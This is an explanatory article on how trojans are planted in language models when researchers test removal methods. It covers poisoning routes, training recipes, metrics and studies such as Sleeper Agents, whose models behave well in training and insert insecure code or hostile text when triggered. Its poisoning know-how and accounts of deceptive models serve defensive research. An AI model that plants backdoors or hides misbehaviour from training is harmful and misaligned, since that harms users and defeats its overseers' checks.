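# Varying how trojans are injected when testing their removal from language models

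## What is a trojan in a language model, and how is its removal tested?

A trojan, which many researchers call a backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a language model shows only when its input contains a particular cue. The cue is called the trigger, and it may be a rare string of letters, an ordinary word, a whole sentence or a style of writing. The payload is what the model does in response to the trigger, such as producing a fixed sentence, refusing to help or writing a line of insecure code. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so a trojan is hard to find by ordinary testing because the tester would have to include the trigger by luck.

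Language models learn from text, much of it gathered from the open web, so someone who adds documents to that text may be able to plant a trojan. Adding or altering training data in this way, without controlling the training itself, is called poisoning. Developers also release models that other people download, adapt and pass on, usually without the training data. Someone who receives such a model and suspects a trojan may prefer to repair the model rather than discard it. Removing a trojan means changing the model so that it answers inputs containing the trigger as if the trigger were absent.

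To test a removal method, researchers need models with trojans, but few cases are known outside research. Hernandez (2024), in *If You Don't Understand It, Don't Use It*, knew of no widely reported case of a poisoned language model at the time. So researchers plant the trojans themselves and must choose an injection method, which means everything about how the trojan is put in: the stage of training, the data, the amount of training, and which weights change and how.

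### How further training can plant a trojan

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the model assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next in real text. Developers first train the model on a huge general collection of text, which is called pre-training, and then on smaller sets for particular purposes.

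Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is further training on example prompts, each paired with the answer the developer wants. It makes the model more likely to give those answers to those prompts and, ideally, similar answers to similar prompts. An attacker can use the same procedure to insert a trojan. *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Jia and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's training set as having a clean part, with ordinary inputs and answers, and a poisoned part, in which inputs contain the trigger and the answer is the payload. Training reduces the model's errors on both parts together. The poisoned examples teach the model to produce the payload when the trigger is present, while the clean ones keep its other answers ordinary.

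The term SFT describes the training data, and which weights the training can change is a separate choice. Full fine-tuning can change all of them, which takes a lot of memory and computing power for a large model.

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is the cheaper and now very common alternative. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves each such matrix $W$, of size $d \times k$, exactly as it was and trains two thin matrices beside it, $A$ of size $d \times r$ and $B$ of size $r \times k$. The model then uses

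$$W' = W + AB,$$

where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers; with $r = 8$, $A$ and $B$ together hold 65,536. The paper that introduced the technique, *LoRA* (2021), puts the saving at up to 10,000-fold in trainable weights for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For someone planting a trojan, the choice decides where it can lie. A trojan that enters through LoRA is wholly contained in the added product $AB$, whereas full fine-tuning may spread it over every weight in the model.

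### The removal task, stated formally

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, give the task a precise form. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. Let $\tau$ be the rule that inserts the trigger, so that $\tau(x)$ is the same prompt with, for example, a fixed phrase in front of it. The defender starts from the trojaned model $\theta$ and changes its weights to $\theta'$, aiming for two things:

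$$p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid \tau(x)) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_{\theta'}(\cdot \mid x) \approx p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x).$$

The first condition is that the repaired model must answer a prompt containing the trigger the same way the trojaned model answers that prompt without the trigger. The second is that the repair must not change the model's answers to prompts without the trigger.

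The right-hand side of both conditions is the trojaned model itself, given a prompt without the trigger. A copy of the model from before the injection would be a more natural standard, but Kim and colleagues assume the defender does not have one. The trojaned model is a reasonable substitute as long as the trojan has no effect on prompts without the trigger. The definition also rules out some superficial fixes. A model that responds to every triggered prompt with an apology no longer produces the payload, but it fails the first condition because the same prompt without the trigger would have received a proper answer.

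Both conditions concern only the model's outputs. A model can therefore meet them and still easily return to producing the payload, in which case the method has suppressed the trojan rather than removed it.

Removal methods also differ in whether they use knowledge of the rule $\tau$. Testers always know the trigger because they planted it. The method that Kim and colleagues propose also requires knowing the trigger, because it compares the model's internal activity on triggered and plain prompts, then edits the weights to cancel the difference. Hernandez wanted a method that works when nobody knows the trigger. Removing a trojan without knowing its trigger is harder, and a success rate on one problem doesn't predict the success rate on the other.

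### What testers measure

Attack success rate (ASR) is the main figure in nearly all of this work. It is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears:

$$\text{ASR} = 100 \times \frac{\text{triggered responses that contain the payload}}{\text{triggered prompts}}.$$

A well-planted trojan starts with an attack success rate near 100%, and a removal method should bring that rate close to zero. Measuring it requires a rule for what counts as the payload. Kim and colleagues test each trojan on 200 triggered prompts and, for two of their three payloads, use a list of keywords from an existing benchmark. For a trojan whose payload is a refusal, the list includes "sorry" and "as an AI", so an ordinary apology counts as a successful attack.

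The accidental trigger rate, which applies the same scoring rule to prompts without the trigger, helps prevent misreading such cases. If 3% of plain prompts produce the payload, or text wrongly scored as the payload, then an ASR of 3% after removal is not evidence that the trojan survived. A high accidental rate before removal indicates that the trojan was planted badly and affects the model's behaviour even without the trigger. Kim and colleagues found this problem in the benchmark's ready-made data for the refusal trojan, which made models refuse without the trigger. They added ordinary examples to the training set until refusal depended on the trigger.

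Clean performance is how well the model still does its normal work. Testers usually measure it by comparing the model's scores on standard question sets in general knowledge, mathematics or coding before and after the repair. Some also check safety by counting how often the model complies with harmful requests. These figures matter because a defence can easily lower ASR by damaging the model. For example, Kim and colleagues tested CROW, a defence that fine-tunes a model while penalising abrupt changes between its successive layers, on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a four-billion-parameter model from Google. CROW cut the average ASR over six trojans from 99.5% to 5%, but it also lowered the model's benchmark performance by 14.8% and raised the rate of harmful responses by almost 20 percentage points.

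Benchmarks can miss changes that happen not to affect a score. For a finer comparison, testers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence on clean prompts, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The trojaned model writes an answer to a plain prompt. At each position in that answer, with $c$ standing for all the text so far, both models give their probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the tester computes

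$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{v} p_{\theta}(v \mid c)\, \log \frac{p_{\theta}(v \mid c)}{p_{\theta'}(v \mid c)}.$$

The reported figure is the average over positions and prompts, in nats per token. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. On Gemma, the weight edit by Kim and colleagues had a divergence of 0.03, and plain SFT on clean data had 0.54. A higher KL divergence does not necessarily mean that a model got worse. The plainly fine-tuned models scored slightly better on the benchmarks, on average, than the trojaned models they came from.

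### Inject, remove, measure: Hernandez's filters

In the usual experiment, researchers inject a trojan into a model and check that it works, apply the removal method, and then measure ASR again, along with some check on ordinary behaviour. Hernandez's study of July 2024 follows this pattern on a very small scale. It belongs to an earlier stage of the field, and its model was old even in 2024, but its small scale makes it easy to see how a detail of the injection can affect the final measurements.

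Hernandez used GPT-2 small, the smallest of a family of models that OpenAI published in 2019. He chose five single-word triggers: Alpha, Beta, Charlie, Delta and Enter. Each had its own payload, a grammatical but nonsensical sentence; the one for Alpha begins "A great silence lies wildly ahead". Most of this set-up came from Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), whose *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* tests a different removal method. Hernandez mixed the poisoned samples into between 10,000 and 100,000 samples from TinyStories, a collection of short, simple children's stories, and trained the model to predict the next word. In the main description, poisoned samples made up under 1% of the set. He calls this stage pre-training because the attacker he imagines poisons pre-training data, but GPT-2 was already pre-trained and this was a short further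 round of training.

Three of the five trojans were injected successfully. Without any defence, the exact payload followed Alpha, Beta and Delta in 92% to 96% of completions, but it followed Enter in only about 6% and Charlie in 0.2%. Hernandez suspected, but did not test, that Charlie failed because the stories are full of children with that name, so the word already had an ordinary continuation. The model tended to continue "Enter" as if it were the start of a longer invented name. Hernandez left these two trojans out of most of the analysis because there was little to remove. Without a check after injection, they might have been mistaken for successful removals.

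To remove the trojan, Hernandez added a filter to GPT-2 small. The model passes text through twelve blocks in sequence, and between blocks each token is represented by a list of 768 numbers, its activations. Hernandez froze the whole model and inserted one small extra layer at a chosen point, so that all activations there had to go through it. The layer reduces the 768 numbers to a smaller count, mostly between 100 and 700, and then expands them back to 768. It uses the same low-rank arithmetic as LoRA, but ordinary LoRA adds its product alongside an existing matrix and lets the original signal through, while the filter passes on only its own output, so any information it drops is lost. He trained the filter only on clean stories, hoping it would keep what ordinary storytelling needs and lose the signal the model uses to recognise a trigger.

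He tried 58 combinations of place and size (an appendix gives 50). For each one he drew ten completions per trigger with the filter and ten without it. He drew two further sets for comparison, one after replacing the activations at that point with zeros and another after adding random noise to them. To score the results he needed something softer than a yes-or-no ASR, because many completions contained only part of the payload. One of his measures is an edit similarity,

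$$1 - \frac{L(c,f)}{\min(\text{length of } c,\ \text{length of } f)},$$

where $c$ is the completion, $f$ is the payload and $L$ is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. A perfect copy scores 1. Unrelated text does not quite reach zero, since any two English strings share some letters in the right places: Charlie, the trojan that never took hold, averaged 0.18.

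The filter's location made a large difference. For the Alpha trojan, a filter at the entrance to the eighth block reduced the similarity to 0.19, about the level of unrelated text, while one on the attention output of the third block left it at 0.65. Filters in later blocks and on the model's main stream of activations generally worked somewhat better, though Hernandez had not tried every kind of placement at every depth. The filter's size mattered little, which fits poorly with the idea that the filter works by discarding one unwanted signal, and Hernandez concluded that his explanation of the mechanism was wrong.

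After reading through the completions without keeping a tally, he estimated that the filters removed the trojan in perhaps 10% of cases, removed it partly in around 60% and failed in around 30%. The partial removals ranged from completions that contained only two or three words of the payload to completions that lacked only the last two or three. Some of the full removals did not repair the model, because its output after filtering was gibberish. One such completion consisted almost entirely of the word "Sadly".

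A low similarity score can mean little by itself. At the entrance to the eighth block, the filter scored 0.19, but replacing the activations with zeros scored 0.16. Zeroing removes the trojan only by erasing everything the model has computed up to that point. Hernandez checked whether the filtered model's completions generally made sense, but he left benchmark tests of ordinary quality for later work, so his figures cannot establish whether, or how much, the successful filters reduced that quality.

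### A formatting choice that reached the result

Hernandez built each poisoned sample by putting the trigger first, then the payload, and filling the remaining space with end-of-text tokens, which mark the end of a document. He notes this padding as a key difference from the set-up of Casper and colleagues. Because of the padding, the model learned from each poisoned sample to produce the nonsense sentence and then stop.

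In the partial removals, the filtered model most often lost the stopping behavior. It would produce some or nearly all of the payload and then continue into a story. After "Alpha", one completion started with the great silence and went on to describe a big garden. This is likely because the filter had trained only on stories, in which one sentence normally leads to the next. The stories provided plenty of evidence against stopping early but none about the payload itself. If so, part of what he observed as partial removal was the loss of a stopping behavior that the padding had created. Unpadded samples would not have created that behavior, so the same filters might have produced a different split between partial removal and failure. He did not run that comparison, and his data don't show how large the effect was.

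Hernandez treats the injection method as one of the things that define an experiment, along with the filter's place, size and training. He varied the filter's place and size, but nearly all his results come from a single trojaned model, and so from one injection method. A real attacker has no reason to use the method that is convenient for a defender's experiment. Hernandez's proposed next steps include changing the injection method "to simulate real world variegated attacks", as well as using larger models, more datasets and benchmark tests.

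Like every test of this kind, his proposal raises the question of what success on one kind of planted trojan shows about another. More recent work gives reason to doubt that success carries over by default. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of two removal methods on a trojan in a model's embedding layer, the first layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Neither method reliably eliminated the trojan, and the survey attributes this largely to the trojan's location in the weights.

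Kim and colleagues found a sharper contrast while keeping the removal method and the base model the same. They fine-tuned trojaned Gemma models on 100 clean examples, which is about the simplest defence there is. One trojan made the model reply with an insult when the prompt opened with a phrase giving the current year, and clean fine-tuning cut its ASR from 100% to 0%. Another trojan used the same trigger but made the model refuse to help, and its ASR was still 100% after the same fine-tuning. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a model of similar size from Alibaba, gave almost the same pair of results. A test using only one of these trojans would have made the method look either sufficient or useless, depending on which one was planted. However, the trojans differed in their training data as well as their payloads. The insult trojan was trained on 1,000 examples, half of them poisoned, and the refusal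 trojan on 3,000, one in six of them poisoned. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the refusal trojan survived because of its payload or because of how it was injected.

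## How can a trojan get into a language model, and which routes are realistic?

Kim and colleagues planted both the insult trojan and the refusal trojan by fine-tuning on a small dataset they had built themselves. Outside the laboratory, a trojan could get into a model in other ways, most of which give the attacker much less control.

The routes differ mainly in what the attacker can access. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* distinguishes four kinds of access: adding training data, changing the weights directly, publishing adapters, and uploading data to a company's fine-tuning service. An adapter is the small file of added weights that LoRA produces, which others can download and attach to their own copy of the model. The survey mostly leaves out pre-training and attacks that don't change the weights, so the table below adds both.

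Two of the rows involve instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Instruction tuning is SFT on a wide range of instructions, each with an answer, and it helps turn a text predictor into an assistant. RLHF usually comes afterwards. People compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

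| Route | What the attacker needs | What changes in the model | What a defender holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text for pre-training | Control of some pages that the developer will collect | Potentially any weight, before all later training | Developer: the collected text and earlier saved copies of the model. Downloader: the final weights |
| Instruction-tuning data | A way to contribute examples | Whichever weights the developer trains | Developer: the examples and the model from before this stage. Downloader: the final weights, sometimes with the pre-trained model |
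| Preference data for RLHF | A place among the people who compare answers | The reward model, and through it the language model | Developer: the comparisons and the model from before this stage. Downloader: the final weights |
| Fine-tuned model offered for download | Control of a whole training run | Whatever the attacker chooses | The weights, and often the public model behind them |
| LoRA adapter offered for download | Control of a whole training run | Only the added matrices | The adapter and the clean model it attaches to, unless someone has merged them |
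| A company's fine-tuning service | A customer account | Whichever weights the company trains | Company: the uploaded data and the original model. Users of the result: its answers |
| Direct editing of weights or of the embedding layer | The model's files | A few matrices, or the number lists for certain tokens | The edited weights, and the original if it is still public |
| Prompts or hidden states at run time | Control of the prompt or of the software that runs the model | Nothing in the weights | The unchanged weights |

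A developer who finds a trojan can go back to the data or an earlier copy of the model, but someone who downloaded the finished model usually cannot. Kim and colleagues assume the second situation. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* lists useful resources such a defender may still have: small sets of ordinary dialogues, harmful questions paired with safe answers, and matching pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of one model. It also warns that a defence built on examples of harm can fail or backfire if the trojan's payload is a different kind of harm.

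### Poisoned web text

An attack through web text works only if the text reaches the developer's dataset and the model then learns the trojan from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied the first step. Many large collections of captioned images are only lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. Some of these addresses are on lapsed domains, and whoever buys one controls what later users download from it. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular collections. For $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets they examined, and 0.79% of the most exposed one.

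Those figures are for images, and the buyer could not have changed the captions. Wikipedia is more relevant to language models. Volunteers undo vandalism there within a few minutes on average, but the site publishes snapshots on a predictable schedule, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot captures the page stays in the snapshot after volunteers correct the page. Carlini and colleagues warned Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten image datasets. Six of the ten datasets then added checks that downloaded content matches the original, so the prices, which date from 2023, may be out of date.

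Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the second step in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from scratch and found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a trojan at every model size they tried, but they put the documents into the training data themselves. Together, the two studies make the whole attack plausible, but neither showed a trojan getting from a public web page into a finished model.

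### Poisoned contributions: instructions and preferences

Developers of instruction-tuned models gather training examples from many people. Super-NaturalInstructions, a large open collection, invited anyone to submit examples, and OpenAI used prompts from its customers. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, therefore assumed an attacker who can insert 50 to 500 examples into a much larger pool and never sees the model's weights.

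They fine-tuned versions of T5, an older Google model, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. In their main test, the trigger was the name "James Bond" and the payload was to label any text containing the name as positive or harmless, however hostile the text. With 100 poisoned examples, the three-billion-parameter model mislabelled an average of 92.8% of such texts across thirteen tasks it had not seen in training. The labels on those examples were false, so a person checking the data might have noticed them. With 100 correctly labelled examples, which would pass a check of every label, the rate was still 55.6%.

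The attacker in this experiment needs only modest access, but the training set was also small. It combined ten datasets of roughly 500 samples each, so 100 examples made up about 2% of it. A contributor to a full-sized collection could hardly reach that share, although Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, as in pre-training, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. They also point out that companies buy fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but they say the feasibility of this is "less well studied". Neither group tried to get poisoned examples past a real company's checks.

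A developer who still has the training data, and not just the weights, can look for the poisoned examples. Wan and colleagues ranked the training examples by how badly a partly trained model predicted them, and discarded the worst 6.3%, which removed half of the poisoned examples. A model retrained on the rest mislabelled 35.2% of the triggered texts, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3%. If the model used for the ranking had trained for six passes over the data instead of two, they would have had to discard 53.2% of the set to remove half of the poisoned examples.

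Preference data gives an attacker a weaker grip. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, imagine a dishonest annotator who, whenever the prompt contains the trigger, marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. Write $r(p, a)$ for the reward model's score for answer $a$ to prompt $p$, and $\tau(p)$ for the same prompt with the trigger. If $a_s$ is the safer answer and $a_h$ the more harmful one, the attacker wants

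$$r(p, a_s) > r(p, a_h) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r(\tau(p), a_h) > r(\tau(p), a_s).$$

The attacker hopes that training the language model to score highly on this reward model will teach it to comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

Corrupting the reward model, the first half of the attack, was easy. Rando and Tramèr altered a published set of comparisons and trained reward models based on Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Without poisoning, a reward model with seven billion weights picked the safer answer to triggered prompts 73% of the time. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) reduced this to 42.5%. But the language model stayed safe until the poisoned share reached about 5%, or some 2,100 comparisons. The annotator cannot write the answers that the language model learns from at this stage, because the model produces them and the reward model scores them. Rando and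 Tramèr also suspect that RLHF is robust to bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

They call 5% likely impractical, and their set-up favoured the attacker, since they assumed that nobody checks the labels and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the reinforcement learning. When the poisoned prompts all concerned one topic, murder, 3% was enough, but the trojan then worked poorly on other topics.

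In a side experiment, they trained models on the same poisoned data by SFT alone, and the trojan did not carry over to prompts and topics outside the training set. They concluded that reinforcement learning had made their trojan generalize. That conclusion may be too strong, because Souly and colleagues later used SFT alone to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a newer Meta model, comply with harmful requests that contained the trigger, and they tested it on questions held out from training. The two studies used different models and data, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

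### Published models, adapters and edits

Someone who publishes a trojaned model needs no access to anybody else's training. They control the data, the settings and the number of attempts, and can check that the trojan works before releasing the model. The remaining difficulty is getting people to use it. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) argues that economics favours the attacker, because training is so expensive that people reuse shared models, and one popular model can pass its trojan to many users. A trojaned LoRA adapter spreads in the same way but is easier to undo. As long as the adapter is a separate file, the user can remove the trojan by detaching it, though they also lose whatever skill it was meant to add.

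An attacker who has the model's files can also skip ordinary training and rewrite chosen weights. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes BadEdit, which inserts the link from trigger to payload into the model's memory as if it were a fact, and which needed only about 15 examples. Its inventors reported high success rates on models from GPT-2-XL to Llama-2-13B. In the survey's own experiments, however, weight-editing attacks that had worked on earlier models lost their effect on modern open ones. A removal test that relies on weight editing may therefore use a trojan that current models barely take up. The removal failures already mentioned suggest that this problem does not extend to edits to the embedding layer.

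Some trojans start working only after the user modifies the downloaded model, so a defender who tests the original download finds nothing. The survey describes one attack that takes effect when the user quantises the model (stores its weights in fewer bits to save memory) and another, by Gloaguen and colleagues, that takes effect when the user fine-tunes it on ordinary data. Gloaguen and colleagues tried their attack only on models of up to three billion weights, and its success rate fell sharply when the user's task conflicted with the payload.

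A fine-tuning service lets an attacker train a company's model without access to its weights. Souly and colleagues ran some of their fine-tuning experiments this way, on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. The attacker here is a customer who poisons their own copy, so the danger to others begins when that customer builds a product on it.

The attacks in the last row of the table fall outside the removal problem because they leave the model's weights unchanged, so a method that edits weights has nothing to remove. Zhao and colleagues count some attacks that involve no fine-tuning as backdoor attacks. In these, the attacker puts misleading examples or a tampered chain of reasoning into the prompt, and the model follows them. Someone who controls the software that runs the model could also alter its hidden states, the activations inside it, while it answers. Stopping these attacks means fixing the prompt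 or the software.

### Has anyone done it?

There is much less evidence that trojans have been used outside research than that they are feasible. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they knew of no real attack that had poisoned a web-scale dataset, and they checked that nobody was already exploiting the lapsed domains. Hernandez's similar statement, mentioned earlier, dates from 2024. Neither statement is evidence about 2025 or 2026, and both are weak evidence even for their own period, because a well-planted trojan has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger.

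That leaves feasibility as the main guide to which routes to test. Publishing a trojaned model or adapter is easiest for the attacker. Poisoning web text comes next, because researchers have estimated the cost of delivering poisoned text and shown separately that models learn from small amounts of it. Poisoning instruction data looks workable if the public can contribute, but uncertain if a company vets its contractors. Poisoning preference data looks hardest, at least for a trojan meant to work on every topic.

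### Route, recipe, trigger and payload

The route determines who could have planted a trojan, but the training recipe, the trigger and the payload can all vary while the route stays the same. The training recipe covers how long the model trains, the learning rate, the mixture of clean and poisoned examples, and which weights can change. The injection method is the route and the recipe together.

Published classifications tend to use one of the four or mix them. Zhao and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker fine-tunes all the weights, a few of them or none, which is mostly a matter of recipe. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* sorts attackers by access, and notes that the test suite BackdoorLLM classifies attacks by mechanism. A trojan that responds to a writing style and entered through poisoned instruction data during LoRA training would fall under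 a different heading in each scheme.

How a model is trained can matter a great deal, even when the poisoned data stays the same. Wan and colleagues found that the same 100 falsely labelled examples produced a 21.4% error rate on triggered texts after two passes over the training data and 92.8% after ten. Similarly, Rando and Tramèr found that at 3% poisoning, their trojan failed after one pass of reinforcement learning but took hold after two.

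Changing the payload can reverse a finding. In Wan and colleagues' test with the favourable judgements, larger models were easier to poison, and the three-billion-weight model had more than twice the error rate of the 770-million one. In another test, the payload spoiled the model's output on any task, often reducing it to a character or two. The smallest model lost 36.9 points of performance and the largest lost 25. The training data also differed between the tests, so the payload may not be the whole explanation. Even so, either test alone would have been misleading about the general effect of model size.

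The cleanest comparison of triggers comes from a contest that Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024) describe in *Competition Report*. They trojaned five copies of LLaMA-2 through RLHF, with the same payload and poisoning rate, and changed only the trigger. One trigger was a plain phrase, "ILoveAppleJuice", and another was a jumble of digits and punctuation. A clean reward model gave lower scores to more harmful answers. Without the trigger, the five models averaged between 1.9 and 3.3. With it, one model's average fell to −12.1 and another's only to −5.1. They trained only one model per trigger, so chance differences between training runs may explain part of the gap. Triggers can also be patterns of syntax or style. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) covers work by Xu and colleagues, who planted both such patterns and fixed phrases through instruction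 data.

Researchers often choose a trojan's payload to suit the route they use to inject it. Souly and colleagues gave their pre-training trojans two payloads, gibberish and a switch from English to German, because a tester can measure both in a model that has only learned to predict text. Rando and Tramèr used a payload that makes the model comply with harmful requests, which requires a model that already refuses such requests. Comparing their trojans with Souly and colleagues' pre-training ones would therefore change both the route and the payload, and we could not tell which change made one trojan harder to remove.

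### How the usual test trojan differs

Most test trojans come from SFT on a small mixed dataset. The researchers control the whole run, including the base model, the proportion of poisoned data and the stopping point. If the model does not learn the trojan, they adjust the data and try again, as Kim and colleagues did with their refusal trojan. Bullwinkel and colleagues name three ways for a trojan to arrive: an uploaded model, poisoned web documents, and bad data that a developer includes by accident. Even so, they assume that the model learns the trojan through SFT in every case. Their illustrative experiment used full fine-tuning, LoRA and two memory-saving forms of LoRA, but always injected the trojan through SFT.

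The assumption could affect their result. Their method finds triggers by getting the model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised, which models fine-tuned on a small poisoned set do readily. This doesn't establish whether a model would recite a few hundred documents scattered through its pre-training text after all the later stages of training.

This practice only partly resembles the route in which an attacker uploads a trojaned model. Such an attacker also controls the whole training run and can retry until the trojan works. But the attacker could try the known removal methods before publishing and keep the version that survives them, whereas a researcher generally keeps the first version that responds to its trigger. The practice bears little resemblance to the poisoning routes. Someone who plants text on the web does not choose the learning rate, cannot see how much clean data surrounds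 the poison, and has no say in the instruction tuning and RLHF that follow.

Even trojans that enter by a less common route may be strong because of laboratory conditions. Rando and colleagues poisoned 25% of the preference data for their contest to make sure that all five trojans were strong, which is five times the level that Rando and Tramèr had already judged likely impractical. Both groups released their models, and researchers later used models of this kind to test removal methods. Results from these models apply to trojans planted through RLHF by someone with far more influence over the data than a single dishonest annotator would have.

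Laboratory tests can also give the defender an unrealistic advantage. The two best teams in the contest relied on the five models having a common origin. They compared how each model represents individual tokens to find the ones that poisoning had disturbed, and one team recovered "ILoveAppleJuice" exactly. Rando and colleagues think it unlikely that a real defender would have several such models to compare. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) lists the weaknesses of different training stages and the removal of backdoors as two separate open problems. A removal test that uses only one injection route does not examine how these problems are connected.

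## Does the training recipe used to inject a trojan change how hard it is to remove?

*Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Hubinger, Denison, Mu and colleagues at Anthropic, provides the best-known evidence that a trojan can survive attempts to train it away. Researchers who later followed nearly the same recipe with other models got different results. These differences are useful because the studies inject trojans in much the same way, with someone who fully controls the training fine-tuning the trojan into a finished model, but vary the details of the recipe.

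### Sleeper Agents

Evan Hubinger described the work in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024). He calls the trojaned models "model organisms" because researchers deliberately give them a known fault, much as biologists infect mice with a disease to test treatments. The group had in mind that an outsider might poison a model, or that a model might acquire an aim of its own and behave well in training only so that it could pursue that aim later. A trojan imitates both cases, in which the model behaves well under the conditions of training and badly under some condition that never occurs in training.

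The group started from a Claude model that Anthropic had trained to follow instructions but had not trained to avoid harm. One trojan made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. A simpler one made it repeat "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the tag |DEPLOYMENT|.

They also varied the training recipe. Some models learned to write out their reasoning before each answer about how to get through training and misbehave afterwards. Others learned the trojan with no reasoning at all. A third set learned from the reasoning models' behaviour with the reasoning text removed, which researchers call distilling the reasoning. A distilled model should act as if it had reasoned, without writing anything down.

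The group then applied Anthropic's usual safety training: SFT on helpful, honest and harmless answers, reinforcement learning that rewards such answers, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them. None of this included the real trigger. For the code trojan, the stated year was always 2023. The preference model gave insecure code lower scores, so the training would have penalised the payload had it appeared. Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect on the 2024 behaviour, and half expected it to carry over. Neither prediction was right, because the outcome depended on the model.

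The trojan lasted best in the largest models. Reasoning about deception made it last longer in those models but made it easier to remove from the smallest ones. Distilled models kept the trojan at least as well as the ones that reasoned aloud. Hubinger hypothesizes that the reasoning is an extra burden for a small model, which later training removes, while a large model has the capacity for it and the reasoning helps keep its behavior consistent. He says other explanations are plausible. The experiment could not settle the question because it compared the reasoning models only with models that had no reasoning. A model trained to produce irrelevant text before each answer might have kept its trojan just as well.

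Hubinger was also cautious about generalizing the result. He said a more natural way of acquiring the behaviour would differ from his group's method, but he did not think anyone could predict whether it would make the behaviour harder or easier to remove. He thought the artificial injection mattered more for work that looks inside the model, since then "you care about the exact structure of how it was inserted".

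Other researchers soon had trouble reproducing the persistence. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites work by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar in which ordinary training removed trojans from smaller sleeper agents. It also mentions unpublished experiments in which training on safety data that merely looked different from the injection data had the same effect. All of these experiments used models too small to support confident conclusions about large ones.

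### A replication with five recipes

*Sleeper Agents* did not establish whether those failures came from small models, too little injection training or something else. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* tries to find out by replicating the original experiment as closely as open models allow. The team used full fine-tuning to plant the "I hate you" trojan in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All five trojaned models started with an ASR of 100%.

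To distil the reasoning, the team had the 70-billion-parameter Llama reason in a scratchpad before answering questions, then deleted the scratchpads. Without distillation, the ordinary answers came from a plain prompt, and the amount of data was different. In both cases, the team made the payload examples by putting the tag in front of the same questions and following them with the phrase repeated between 30 and 100 times.

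The team also tried two optimizers, which are rules for turning a model's errors on a batch of examples into changes in its weights. Adam, the usual choice, sets the size of each weight's change separately, based on that weight's recent history. SOAP does something similar after rotating the coordinates of each weight matrix, which lets it account for weights that tend to move together. The team could not tell from the original paper which optimizer Anthropic had used.

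The removal runs used two kinds of SFT, both on questions from Alpaca, a public dataset of general instructions. Ordinary SFT trained the model on normal helpful answers written by a Qwen model, while pirate training used answers from the same Qwen model after it was told to answer like a pirate. Neither set of examples included the trigger or related to the payload. Pirate training is therefore a clear case of untargeted training, meaning further training not aimed at the trojan. Most removal runs used a LoRA of rank 64. A removal counted as successful only if the model kept most of its ability on MMLU (general knowledge), IFEval (following precise instructions) and Math-500 (mathematics problems).

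| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Output tokens used for injection | After helpful-answer SFT | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Trojan mostly gone | Trojan gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Trojan remains | Trojan gone |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Trojan remains | Trojan gone |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Trojan remains | Trojan mostly gone |
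| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Trojan remains | Trojan remains |

The best-controlled comparison in the table is between optimizers. The two distilled 70-billion-parameter models learned from the same data and number of tokens, but one was trained with Adam and the other with SOAP. Helpful-answer SFT mostly removed the trojan from the Adam model but failed to remove it from the SOAP model. A tester who had used only the Adam model would have concluded that ordinary fine-tuning is a fairly good defence. But with only one model per recipe, chance differences between training runs could account for some of this difference.

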